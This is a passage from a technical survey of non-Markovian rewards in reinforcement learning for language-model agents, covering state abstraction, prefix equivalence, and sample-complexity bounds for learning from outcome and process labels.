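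*CoMem* (2026) trains a memory model to summarize the history so that the agent chooses the same actions as it would with the full history. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) studies what a fixed agent has to carry forward to remain competent. A summary can meet either standard and still omit something that affects the reward. Suppose an agent sent a rude email in its first hour and can do nothing more about it. Its best next action is the same whether or not the summary mentions the email, but a grader with the full log will lower the score.

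A penalty for repeated work also depends on the past. In *Memex(RL)* (2026), the agent moves material into an archive and retrieves it by index, and the reward penalizes redundant tool use. Whether a tool call is redundant depends on earlier calls, which the agent may have archived. The same call from the same working context can then be penalized in one episode but not in another. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares summaries with observation masking, which hides old tool outputs but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. With masking, the context would still show that a call was a repeat, but not what the first call returned.

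### Files, tests and tool results

A programming agent's reward often comes from tests on the final files, most of which the agent may never have printed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes reasoning tasks as often closer to a partially observable process than a simple MDP, because the model sees text and tool outputs but not the problem's hidden structure.

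The reward can still be Markovian when it depends on files that the transcript never prints. If the prompt determines the starting files and every command has a predictable effect, then the commands in the transcript determine the final files and the test results. The prefix therefore contains enough information to determine the reward, though extracting it would take a computer.

If some commands have random effects, we can average over the unseen files just as we averaged over the rater's mood. Kausik and colleagues' model doesn't quite cover this case, because its hidden state affects the reward but not what the agent observes next, whereas a hidden file can change what a later command prints. The cancellation still works, because the policy's probabilities depend only on the transcript.

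Suppose a script writes 0 or 1 to a file with equal probability and prints nothing, and the final test passes only if the file contains 1. If the agent runs the script once and never opens the file, its average reward is 1/2 whatever its policy. If it instead opens the file and reruns the script until it finds a 1, the transcript shows this and the average reward is 1. But if the system removes the file checks and reruns from the record, the two transcripts look the same, and the average reward given the text that remains depends on how often the policy checks the file.

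Files left by earlier episodes cause the same kind of problem, because their contents depend on earlier policies. Resetting the machine before each episode removes that dependence.

### Other responses to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Aghajohari and colleagues use its standard formula, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces each response, but the reward still depends only on the prompt and that response.

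A reward for diversity depends on the other responses in the group, which a single response's prefix leaves out. Suppose each group has two responses, each either A or B, and each earns 1 if it differs from the other. If the model answers A with probability $p$, A has an expected reward of $1-p$. This is 0.1 when $p = 0.9$ and 0.5 when $p = 0.5$, so the expected reward of the same text changes with the policy. To make the reward Markovian, we can treat all the prefixes in the group as a single state and their next tokens as a single action.

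GRPO instead updates each response as if its reward depended on that response alone. In the example with two responses, both receive the same diversity reward, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and the model learns nothing from it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a group of $K$ responses, the expected update follows each response's effect on its own reward minus $1/(K-1)$ times its total effect on the others' rewards. The model therefore learns to produce responses that score higher than the rest of their group.

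Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which adds the full effect on the other responses instead of subtracting part of it. On GlobalOpinionQA, which tests how closely a model's answers follow the distribution of human opinion, GRPO converged on the majority answer and ended further from human opinion than the untrained model. Team-GRPO reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.08.

When responses compete in a tournament, each response's reward also depends on its opponents. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) warns that the training reward can't reliably show whether learning has converged, because the opponents change with the policy. The paper therefore measures progress with separate evaluations.

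### Rewards that change during training

Developers may also update the reward model during training. Kausik and colleagues describe repeatedly collecting a batch of feedback on a deployed language model and fine-tuning the model on it. Suppose the developers also refit the reward model on each batch. The first reward model might give high scores to confident answers with invented citations. The policy then learns to write more of these answers, annotators mark them down, and the next reward model gives them low scores.

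Between updates, the reward model is fixed, so its score depends only on the prefix. Over all of training, the score of a given prefix also depends on which responses earlier policies wrote, because the reward model is updated on them. We can describe this as a sequence of MDPs, each with its own Markovian reward. A single MDP for all of training would need the reward model's parameters in its state.

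The penalty for departing from a reference model changes with every policy update. Between updates it is Markovian, as long as the policy and the reference model both receive the whole prefix. If both receive the same shortened context, as in Aghajohari and colleagues' objective, the penalty depends only on that context. It would depend on deleted text if the reference model received the full log while the policy received only the shortened context. Aghajohari and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments, following recent practice.

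## How much of the prefix does the reward need?

Once the state is the whole prefix, every reward that depends only on the text is Markovian. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (Wang and Li, 2025) proves a general result of this kind, that Markovian and non-Markovian decision processes form equivalent categories in the sense of category theory. To tell rewards apart, we can instead count how many prefixes we must distinguish to compute each one.

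### Merging prefixes

Fix a prompt and a reward $r$. Two prefixes $p$ and $q$ of equal length are equivalent if

$$r(pz) = r(qz) \quad \text{for every continuation } z \text{ that completes the response.}$$

In the three-token even-count example, the prefixes 01 and 10 are equivalent because their rows in the reward table are identical, whereas 01 and 11 are not equivalent.

We can use a prefix's equivalence class as the state. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are equivalent and the model writes the token $a$ after each. For any $z$ that completes $pa$, $az$ completes $p$, so $r(paz) = r(qaz)$. Therefore $pa$ and $qa$ are equivalent too. The class and the next token thus determine the next class, and at the last token they determine the reward.

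The equivalence classes are the smallest sufficient state. Let $f$ be any other summary of the prefix that determines the reward and that we can update from its old value and the next token. If $f(p) = f(q)$, appending the same tokens to $p$ and $q$ keeps their summaries equal and gives the same rewards, so $p$ and $q$ are equivalent. At each length, $f$ therefore needs at least as many values as there are classes.

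John Myhill and Anil Nerode used the same construction for finite automata in the late 1950s. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. An automaton that accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them only when it reads a 1.

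In the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two strings are equivalent if every continuation leads to acceptance for both or for neither. A deterministic finite automaton can recognize a set of strings exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. No finite automaton can recognize balanced brackets, for example, because each number of open brackets needs a different ending, and that number has no limit. Responses of bounded length always have finitely many classes, so only the number of classes is informative.

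### Twenty tokens

If responses in the even-count example are 20 tokens long, the model generates each token from a prefix of 0 to 19 tokens, and there are $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ possible prefixes. The smallest sufficient state has one class at the start and two at each of the 19 later steps, or 39 in all. With this state, the table of rewards for the last token needs four entries instead of 1,048,576.

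Other rewards on the same responses give very different counts:

| Reward | Classes over all 20 decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 for an even number of 1s | 39 |
| 1 for one secret response, otherwise 0 | 39 |
| 1 if the last ten tokens repeat the first ten | 3,078 |
| 0 or 1 by a coin toss for each response | about 107,000 |
| A different score for every response | 1,048,575 |

In the last row, no two prefixes of equal length share a score, so we can't merge any of them. With coin tosses, we can merge prefixes only near the end. A prefix of 19 tokens has two possible endings, so there are four possible reward patterns and at most four classes. A prefix of 15 tokens has 32 possible endings and more than four billion possible patterns, so almost all of the 32,768 prefixes of that length will differ.

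All five rewards are Markovian relative to the prefix, and the number of classes distinguishes most of them. However, that number doesn't measure how hard a reward is to learn. The secret-response reward has as few classes as the even-count reward, because the state only has to record whether the text still matches the secret. But a learner that doesn't know the secret has to guess it.

### Early arguments against keeping everything

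Control researchers knew they could put the whole history into the state, but they looked for something smaller. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) point out that searching over policies that map whole histories to actions would take a great deal of computation. They add that finding a small extra state by hand takes "considerable cleverness", and propose an algorithm to build one.

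In their method, the designer writes each reward as a logical formula about the past, such as "coffee has arrived, and somebody asked for it earlier". The algorithm works out what must have been true one step ago for the formula to hold now. "Somebody has asked for coffee" is true now if somebody is asking now or if it was already true a step ago, so one stored yes-or-no value is enough, as it was for the coffee robot. Larger formulas consist of smaller ones that we can update in the same way, so a formula with $m$ parts needs at most $2^m$ labels, however long the episode lasts.

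*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) considers an agent that doesn't know the reward rule and must choose a function $\Phi$ from histories to states. Keeping the whole history, $\Phi(h) = h$, is "always sufficient but not very useful". No state then occurs twice, so the agent cannot use counts to estimate what usually follows a state.

Hutter scores each $\Phi$ by the number of bits needed to describe the sequence of states, plus the bits needed to describe the rewards given those states, plus a penalty for complicated functions. If the state contains too little, the rewards look random and take many bits. If it contains too much, the agent has to describe separate probabilities for a large number of states. In his small example, each observation is a coin flip $o_t$ and the reward is $2o_{t-1} + o_t$, so the last two observations are exactly enough. With the penalty for complicated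 functions set to zero, as in the example, his formulas give these totals for 1,000 steps:

| Observations kept in the state | Total bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,279 |
| 4 | 1,859 |
| 5 | 3,701 |

A state that keeps five observations has a higher cost than one that keeps none, even though only the first is sufficient. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* was mainly a proposal, but *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) turned it into a working algorithm whose states include more of the history in some situations than in others.

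### A learned automaton, a running weight and a running cost

Gaon and Brafman let the agent learn its extra state from experience. One of their two methods uses L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question, whether a given history earns the reward and whether the current automaton is correct. The agent answers the first kind by trying to reproduce the history, and the second by acting until the automaton makes a wrong prediction. L\* keeps a finite list of test continuations and puts two histories in the same state until some test separates them. This is prefix equivalence, but checked on a short list of continuations instead of all of them.

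Gaon and Brafman's other method, EDSM, starts from the tree of all recorded histories and merges branches that don't conflict. They combined each method with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They prove that the L\* version converges to an optimal policy in the limit if a finite automaton can track the reward, the underlying algorithm converges, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

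In the simplest test, the agent chooses among several levers and earns a reward for a particular sequence of pulls, such as lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. Ordinary Q-learning settles on a single lever and earns nothing. L\* did much better than EDSM in this test because the agent could reproduce any history.

In the second test, a robot on a five-by-five grid moved in the intended direction only 60% of the time. When the robot was rewarded for picking up fruit after cleaning every stain, L\* made little progress because the robot could rarely reproduce the history L\* needed. EDSM, combined with R-max, reached a good policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent given the correct automaton. On a task that rewarded picking fruit right after two moves to the right, L\* succeeded and EDSM got stuck. Gaon and Brafman treated any automaton with more than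 20 states as a failure and reran EDSM on shorter histories. Even when a small sufficient state exists, finding it can therefore take millions of steps.

If the designer knows more about the form of the reward, one number may replace the history. Pitis, in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that including a history of $H$ steps in the state could require on the order of $(|S|+|A|)^H$ states, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. He replaces the history with one running weight for each objective.

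Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis's solution is to update each objective's weight after every step, multiplying it by the objective's own discount factor and dividing it by a shared one. If the shared factor is 0.9, the weight on play falls to $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ on the second day. Another day of play is then worth $0.56 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 3.00 \approx 2.98$, which is less than 3.00, so the agent works. The state must include this weight, which needs little memory but may take infinitely many values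 because it is a real number.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an agent that an observer may stop, such as a self-driving car with an uncomfortable passenger. Each action has a hidden cost, and the probability that the observer stops the episode at step $h$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t(s_t,a_t) - b\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $b$ sets the observer's initial patience. This probability depends on the whole drive, but only through the total cost. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that if the agent knows the costs, a policy that uses only the current state and the running total does as well as the best policy that uses the full history. When the costs are unknown, the agent can estimate them from every step, because the observer's decision not to intervene is also informative. The running total is sufficient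 only because the costs add up. If two moderate mistakes bothered the passenger more than one large mistake with the same total cost, the agent would have to store more.

### Finding the smallest state

*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an exact smallest state exists for one class of problems and shows how to compute it. In these problems, the agent sees part of the state but not a hidden mode, which takes one of finitely many values. The mode doesn't affect what the agent sees next, and each visible transition permutes the modes in a fixed way. The even-count reward fits this description, with parity as the hidden mode, because writing a 1 swaps "even" and "odd" and writing a 0 leaves them unchanged.

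The computation first groups modes that earn the same immediate rewards. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups after the same transition, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. Zhang and colleagues prove that the result is the coarsest grouping that preserves rewards and transitions. If the agent knows its initial group, the memory it needs to track the group exactly is the largest number of groups that share an observation. In one experiment, the grouping reduced 216 states to 25 without changing any reward or optimal value.

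The class is narrow and excludes even the coffee robot. A delivery turns the robot's extra variable off whether it was on or off, so it maps two values to one, which a permutation cannot do. Zhang and colleagues also prove that recorded data may not be enough to find the groups. Two processes with different smallest states can produce identical logs if the logged policy never takes the action that would distinguish them. Similarly, two text prefixes might look equivalent in a dataset only because nobody wrote the continuation that would distinguish them.

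Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to determine exactly how much history the reward needs. The designer fixes the number of internal states, and the agent learns to update its state and to act in ways that increase the total reward. They derive a formula for the gradient and prove that training approaches a point where small changes to the parameters no longer help. They don't prove that the resulting policy is the best possible or that the state is minimal. On five small tasks, such as balancing a pole from velocity readings alone, the method outperformed two others that train the state to predict future observations.

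The minimal state may also be a poor input for a neural network. In several environments in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026), a network that could select redundant parts of the history substantially outperformed one that received only the minimal state.

### Checklists and human judgement

The number of states is easy to bound if the reward is a checklist. Suppose a grader adds points for ten items, such as giving the museum's opening hours or mentioning the ticket price, and each item counts once the response has included it. The state only has to record which items the response already contains, so there are at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ classes at each step. By comparison, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{2300}$ prefixes of 500 tokens. The formulas of Bacchus and colleagues have the same structure, with a fixed number of points for each condition that holds.

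Other items need more, such as a running count for a 200-word limit. An item that penalizes contradictions requires a record of every claim that a later sentence might contradict. Thirty independent yes-or-no claims give $2^{30}$ classes, more than a billion, but the agent can store the record in 30 bits, so a large number of classes doesn't always mean a large memory. An item such as "explains the idea clearly" puts no obvious limit on the state, because the grader may draw on any part of the text.

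For human judgement in general, the exact smallest state is probably close to the whole prefix. Suppose two prefixes differ only in whether the museum opens "at nine" or "at 9", and the continuation says, "As I wrote above, the museum opens 'at nine'." The quotation is accurate after one prefix and slightly inaccurate after the other, so a careful enough judge would give different scores. A similar continuation exists for almost any pair of prefixes. Two prefixes are exactly equivalent only if they lead to the same scores after every possible continuation, including ones that a language model would hardly ever write.

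### When scores are nearly equal

A reward model's scores cause the same difficulty without any unusual continuations. The scores are real numbers, and changing "nine" to "9" will usually move them slightly, say from 2.31 to 2.32. Exact equivalence would then keep the prefixes apart over a difference that has no practical importance. We can allow for small differences by measuring the distance between two prefixes of equal length as

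$$d(p,q) = \max_z \big| r(pz) - r(qz) \big|$$

and merging prefixes whose distance is at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Merging with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ loses two useful properties of exact equivalence. There may no longer be a single best grouping. If three prefixes always lead to scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.1, we can merge the middle one with either of the others, but we can't merge all three. Errors can also build up, whereas exact merging introduces none. Suppose the agent stores one representative prefix for each group and, after every token, replaces the extended representative with that of its new group. Each replacement can change the eventual score by up to $\varepsilon$, so after $T$ tokens the score may be off by as much as $T\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.001, the score of a 1,000-token response could be off by as much as 1 point.

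The maximum in $d$ still gives an improbable continuation as much influence as a common one. We could instead average the difference over the continuations that a particular language model is likely to write. This would probably merge "at nine" with "at 9", but the grouping would then depend on the policy, and prefixes that we merge for one language model might need to be separate for another that often quotes itself. Hutter makes a similar point about a robot with a camera, which can ignore small details of an image when it is driving a car but not when it is buying a painting that may be a copy.

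## How many more samples does a history-sized state require?

With 20-token responses, the even-count reward needs 39 states, but there are over a million prefixes. Whether using the whole prefix as the state requires far more data depends on what the learner still has to find out. It must learn the reward and may also have to learn the transitions. Its data must also contain good responses often enough for it to recognize them, which is the problem of coverage. A larger state can increase the data needed for each of these, but for different reasons.

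### Transitions

Kausik and colleagues study an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The next state depends only on the current state and action, but the reward may depend on the whole history. If we give a standard algorithm the history as its state, it has to learn what follows each of roughly $(SA)^H$ histories separately. Kausik and colleagues put the number of samples needed at $(SA)^{\Omega(H)}$, where $\Omega(H)$ means the exponent grows at least in proportion to $H$. With ten states, four actions and 20 steps, $(SA)^H$ is about $10^{32}$.

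The learner can avoid this cost, because the transitions don't depend on the history. The paper's algorithm POR-UCRL learns the transitions on the original small state and uses histories only for the reward. It keeps every transition model and reward function that fits the data reasonably well, then follows the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. Kausik and colleagues measure its regret, which is the total reward it loses over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they show that the regret is very likely to be at most of order

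$$\Big(pS\sqrt{HA} + \sum_{h} \sqrt{d_{E,h}\, d_{C,h}}\Big)\sqrt{T},$$

where $p$ is the number of steps with feedback and the sum runs over those steps. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions. In the example, with feedback once per episode, it is about 89 instead of a number with more than 30 digits.

A language model needs no samples to learn transitions, because the learner knows before training that each token simply extends the prefix. This holds even though the number of prefixes still grows exponentially. When a user or a software tool adds text, the learner needs some samples for transitions again, because it doesn't know in advance what that text will be. For ordinary text generation, it needs samples only for reward learning and coverage.

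### Learning the reward

The second term of the bound contains two dimensions instead of the number of states. The covering dimension $d_C$ measures how many reward functions the learner considers possible. It is the logarithm of the number of functions needed for every candidate to be within $1/T$ of one of them on every history.

The eluder dimension $d_E$ measures how long a learner can keep encountering histories whose rewards it can't predict from earlier ones. It is the length of the longest list of histories such that, for each history, two candidate functions nearly agree on all the earlier histories but disagree on this one.

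In the earlier example, responses have 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1, and feedback comes only at the end. Suppose the learner knows that the reward is 1 when certain positions contain an even number of 1s, but not which positions count. There are $2^{20}$ possible sets of positions, so the covering dimension is $\ln 2^{20} \approx 14$. The eluder dimension is 20, because the learner can work out which positions count from the scores of the 20 responses that contain a single 1.

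Now suppose the learner knows only that one secret response earns 1 and all others earn 0. There are again $2^{20}$ candidates, but a failed guess rules out only one of them. The learner can therefore try more than a million responses and still be unable to predict the next one's reward.

| What the learner knows beforehand | Covering dimension | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Even count over an unknown set of positions | 14 | 20 |
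| One secret response earns 1 | 14 | 1,048,575 |
| Every response earns 0 or 1 | 726,817 | 1,048,576 |

Every row has the same prefixes, so the number of prefixes can't explain the differences. Kausik and colleagues note that both dimensions equal $d$ if the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. A checklist of ten items with an unknown number of points for each therefore has dimension ten, whether the responses are 20 tokens long or 2,000. Learning the reward with a history-sized state takes many more samples only if the learner can't use what it knows about one history to predict the reward of another.

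### The combination lock

Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock to show how much the timing of feedback matters. The lock has $H$ digits with $A$ options for each. It clicks after a digit only if that digit and all the earlier ones are correct, and the click may be too faint to hear.

Suppose the lock has four digits, each with ten options, and clicks audibly when a digit is right. The agent can try the options for one digit until it hears a click, then move on to the next, so it needs at most 40 attempts. If the lock gives a sign only when the whole combination is right, the agent may need as many as 10,000.

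Kausik and colleagues prove that when feedback comes only at the end of an episode, any algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{A^H T}$, or an average loss of at least order $\sqrt{A^H/T}$ per episode. Ignoring constants, getting that average down to 0.1 takes at least $100 A^H$ episodes, which is a million for the four-digit lock and $10^{22}$ for a 20-digit one.

With a click at every digit, the dimension that matters is $A$, the number of options per digit, however long the combination is. POR-UCRL's guarantee doesn't improve in this way, because the algorithm learns a separate reward function for each digit, and the eluder dimension at digit $h$ is still at least $A^h$. GOLF, an existing algorithm, learns how much reward to expect after each action and uses the Bellman equation to connect consecutive steps. Kausik and colleagues show that once GOLF's errors on the earlier digits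 are small, only $A$ possibilities remain for the next digit.

GOLF achieves this with the whole history as its state. Learning can therefore be fast with a history-sized state if feedback arrives at every step and the algorithm carries what it has learned from one step to the next. Kausik and colleagues also conclude that, in practice, one network should estimate values at all steps instead of a separate network for each.

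### The lock as an experiment

In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) argue that language models would gain more from reinforcement learning if they worked from a compact state instead of a growing history. Most of their evidence comes from puzzles, but they begin with a small lock experiment.

Their lock has ten positions in a row and two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every move gives a reward of -1 except the move that reaches the goal. They trained two small neural networks with deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The network that received the current position learned the sequence and stabilized within 30,000 steps, while the one that received the list of all previous actions had not reached the goal after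 800,000.

The training method must have contributed to the failure, because the number of histories can't fully explain it. Ten two-way choices give only 1,024 combinations, and an agent that moves at random gets ten in a row right about once every 2,046 moves, or about 390 times in 800,000 moves.

The two agents also received different information. The first agent can tell from its current position whether its last move was correct. The second agent sees only its own actions, and it can't work out its position from them unless it already knows the combination. The experiment therefore varies the feedback as well as the state, and Kausik and colleagues showed that feedback alone can make an exponential difference.

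### Histories that meet in the same state

Yuan and Xie also prove two bounds on the gap between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the best policy found during training. Let $\pi^{(t)}$ be the policy at update $t$, and let $d_h^{\pi}(\cdot)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces a given history and action at step $h$. Proposition 1, for a learner that uses action histories, says that the gap is at most

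$$H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} \sqrt{\max_{t,h}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(t)}}\!\left[\left(\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(\text{history, action})}{d_h^{\pi^{(t)}}(\text{history, action})}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error left by imperfect optimization, and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the typical error in estimating an action's advantage. The advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice.

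Proposition 2, which covers a learner that uses states, has the same form, but its ratio compares how often the two policies reach the same state and action. It also adds the term $2H^3\varepsilon_{\mathcal P}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathcal P}$ is the chance that the learner's model of the environment predicts the wrong next state.

The even-count task shows how far apart the bounds can be. Suppose $\pi^*$ always writes one particular 20-token response with an even number of 1s, while the training policy generates each token as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training policy writes that response with probability $2^{-20}$, so the square root in Proposition 1 is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the state records only whether the count is even or odd, each state-token pair has probability 1/4 under the training policy after the first step, and the square root in Proposition 2 is 2.

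Yuan and Xie illustrate the propositions with the lock instead, where the histories form a tree with about $A^H$ branches and the positions form a chain of length $H$. However, the two ratios in the propositions are equal for this lock, so the size of the state is a poor guide to coverage. The best policy is at position $h$ on step $h$, and the training policy can be there only if all its earlier moves were correct, so it is exactly as unlikely to reach the right position as to produce the right history. The even-count state has a much smaller ratio because many histories lead to it.

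### From outcome labels to process labels

A reward model usually learns from outcome labels, which rate each response as a whole, rather than process labels, which show which steps were good. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning without process labels need not take many more samples if the data have good coverage.

Their method splits a dataset of scored trajectories in two (a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode). On one half, it looks for a reward function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals, by minimizing

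$$\sum_{\text{trajectories}} \Big(R - \sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat r(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2 .$$

It then uses $\hat r$ to label every step in the other half, and gives these process labels to any algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. Suppose there are $n$ trajectories, their true totals lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward is one of $|\mathcal R|$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in judging a policy by $\hat r$ is at most of order

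$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the coverage, the largest ratio between how often that policy and the data-collecting policy reach the same state and action. The number of states does not appear.

Errors on different steps can cancel, so it isn't obvious that this should work. If $\hat r$ overrates the first half of a trajectory by 0.5 and underrates the second half by 0.5, the total is correct. A policy that combined the same first half with a different second half would get the wrong score.

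Jia and colleagues rule this out with a lemma that relies on the Markov property. Suppose many trajectories pass through the same state, and $\hat r$ overrates some of their first halves but not others. What happens after that state doesn't depend on which first half led to it, so the second halves can't consistently cancel the error, and the predicted totals won't fit the data. If the totals do fit well, the error accumulated before any commonly visited state must be nearly constant across the paths that lead there. This keeps the total error small for other policies that visit the same states.

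The cancellation argument does not help when states are prefixes, because different beginnings never lead to the same state. The theorem still holds, but $C$ now accounts for all the difficulty.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The bound then includes a factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where response scores range from 0 to $V_{\max}$. When $V_{\max}$ is 5, the exponential part alone is about 22,000. They regard this exponential dependence as inherent in the model.

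A learner that can generate completions has another way to obtain process labels. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward without changing which policies are best. For text with a terminal reward, a token's advantage is the change it makes to the prefix value, so these rewards telescope like those in the coin-toss row of the earlier table. Jia and colleagues also show that using action values as rewards can lead to a worse policy. Action values do not telescope, so they would reward a promising prefix again at each step.

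### When every step has to succeed

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study how the number of outcome-labeled trajectories a learner needs depends on the number of steps, $H$. Each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only a noisy total. Their algorithm needs about $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, where $C$ is the coverage of that policy. They also construct problems with $C$ at most 2 in which any algorithm needs at least order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

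For process labels, the corresponding lower bound from earlier work is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie's hard problems have one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so they attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ rewards into one label. For a 100-step task, that factor is 100, which is large but not exponential in $H$. Learning from comparisons has the same leading dependence on $H$ and $C$.

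The cost becomes exponential if the outcome is a product instead of a sum, so that it is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. For a family of such problems with coverage at most 2, Ren and Xie show that for any learner, the expected loss on the worst problem is at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

To get below 1/8, the learner needs more than $2^{H-2}$ trajectories. This is 262,144 for 20 steps and about $3\times10^{29}$ for 100 steps.

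Coverage can be good even when learning takes that many samples. Suppose each step has two possible actions, only one of which is right, and the data-collecting policy chooses between them by coin toss. If the state is just the step number, the best policy takes each right action twice as often as the data-collecting policy does, so the coverage is 2. But only one trajectory in $2^H$ succeeds, and all the others have the label 0, which doesn't indicate which steps were wrong.

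Ren and Xie measure the loss of information with a coefficient $\kappa$, which compares how much two candidate rewards differ on individual steps with how much their predicted outcomes differ. Suppose two candidates differ only in which first action counts as right. Their step rewards differ in every trajectory, but their outcomes differ only when all the later actions are right, which has probability $2^{-(H-1)}$. The coefficient is therefore at least $2^{H-1}$. Under some further conditions, Ren and Xie prove that the number of samples needed is polynomial in $H$ when $\kappa$ and a related coefficient for the Bellman equation are small.

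### Coverage on prefixes

Jia and colleagues remark that when the state contains all the tokens so far, state-action coverage "essentially reduces" to trajectory coverage. The following derivation of this claim is inferred from the definitions.

Fix a prompt $x$. Let $\pi$ be the policy we want to evaluate and $\mu$ the policy that collected the data. A language model can reach a given prefix and write $y_t$ only by writing exactly the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_t$, which I abbreviate as $y_{1:t}$. Coverage is therefore the largest value of $\pi(y_{1:t}\mid x)/\mu(y_{1:t}\mid x)$ over all lengths and texts. We can write this ratio as

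$$\frac{\pi(y_{1:t}\mid x)}{\mu(y_{1:t}\mid x)} = \sum_z \mu(z \mid x, y_{1:t})\, \frac{\pi(y_{1:t}z\mid x)}{\mu(y_{1:t}z\mid x)},$$

where $z$ runs over all ways to complete the response. The right-hand side is a weighted average of ratios for complete responses. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no unfinished prefix has a larger ratio than all its completions, and

$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

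On prefix states, coverage is therefore the largest probability ratio for a whole response. Small differences between the policies multiply as the response grows. Suppose $\mu$ gives each token of some response a probability of 0.75 and $\pi$ gives it 0.9. The ratio is 1.2 per token, but over 100 tokens it is $1.2^{100}$, or about $8\times10^7$. Jia and colleagues' bound then requires about 80 million times as many trajectories as it would if coverage were 1.

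When every step has to succeed, history augmentation lets us treat success as a terminal reward on the prefix. The total reward is then a sum, so Ren and Xie's polynomial bound for sums applies. But in the coin-toss example, the best policy always writes the one successful sequence, which the data-collecting policy writes with probability $2^{-H}$.

| State | Form of the outcome | Coverage | Trajectories needed |
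|---|---|---|---|
| Step number | Product of step rewards | 2 | At least order $2^H$ |
| Whole prefix | Sum of step rewards | $2^H$ | At most about $H^4 2^H/\varepsilon^2$ |

Treating the whole prefix as the state makes the reward additive, but the exponential sample requirement remains and now comes from coverage. This is also an inference from the two papers' definitions and bounds. It makes sense because the learner has the same data and is looking for the same sequence in both cases.

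### Judging an early step

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) derives an exponential sample requirement differently, from how much information a final label carries about an early step. Emadi first groups texts with the same content into one abstract state, such as "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5". If different abstract states often lead to the same next state, the effect of an early mistake becomes harder to detect with every later step.

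Let $\eta<1$ be an upper limit on the fraction of the statistical difference between two groups of trajectories that survives one step. If the groups differ by $\Delta^2$ just after step $t$, the difference in their final labels is at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$. A test with total error $\epsilon$ then needs at least

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

labels when the denominator is at most 1. With $\eta=0.9$, $\Delta^2=0.1$ and a million labels, Emadi calculates that we can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta=0.7$, the limit is about 32 steps. Generating more completions from the same point helps less than one might expect if their outcomes are correlated. A correlation of 0.1 makes any number of completions worth at most ten independent ones.

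Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues' result doesn't apply in his setting, because coverage there grows exponentially with the number of steps. He also suggests that this loss of information explains why value networks trained on outcomes sometimes predict almost the same value for every early step.

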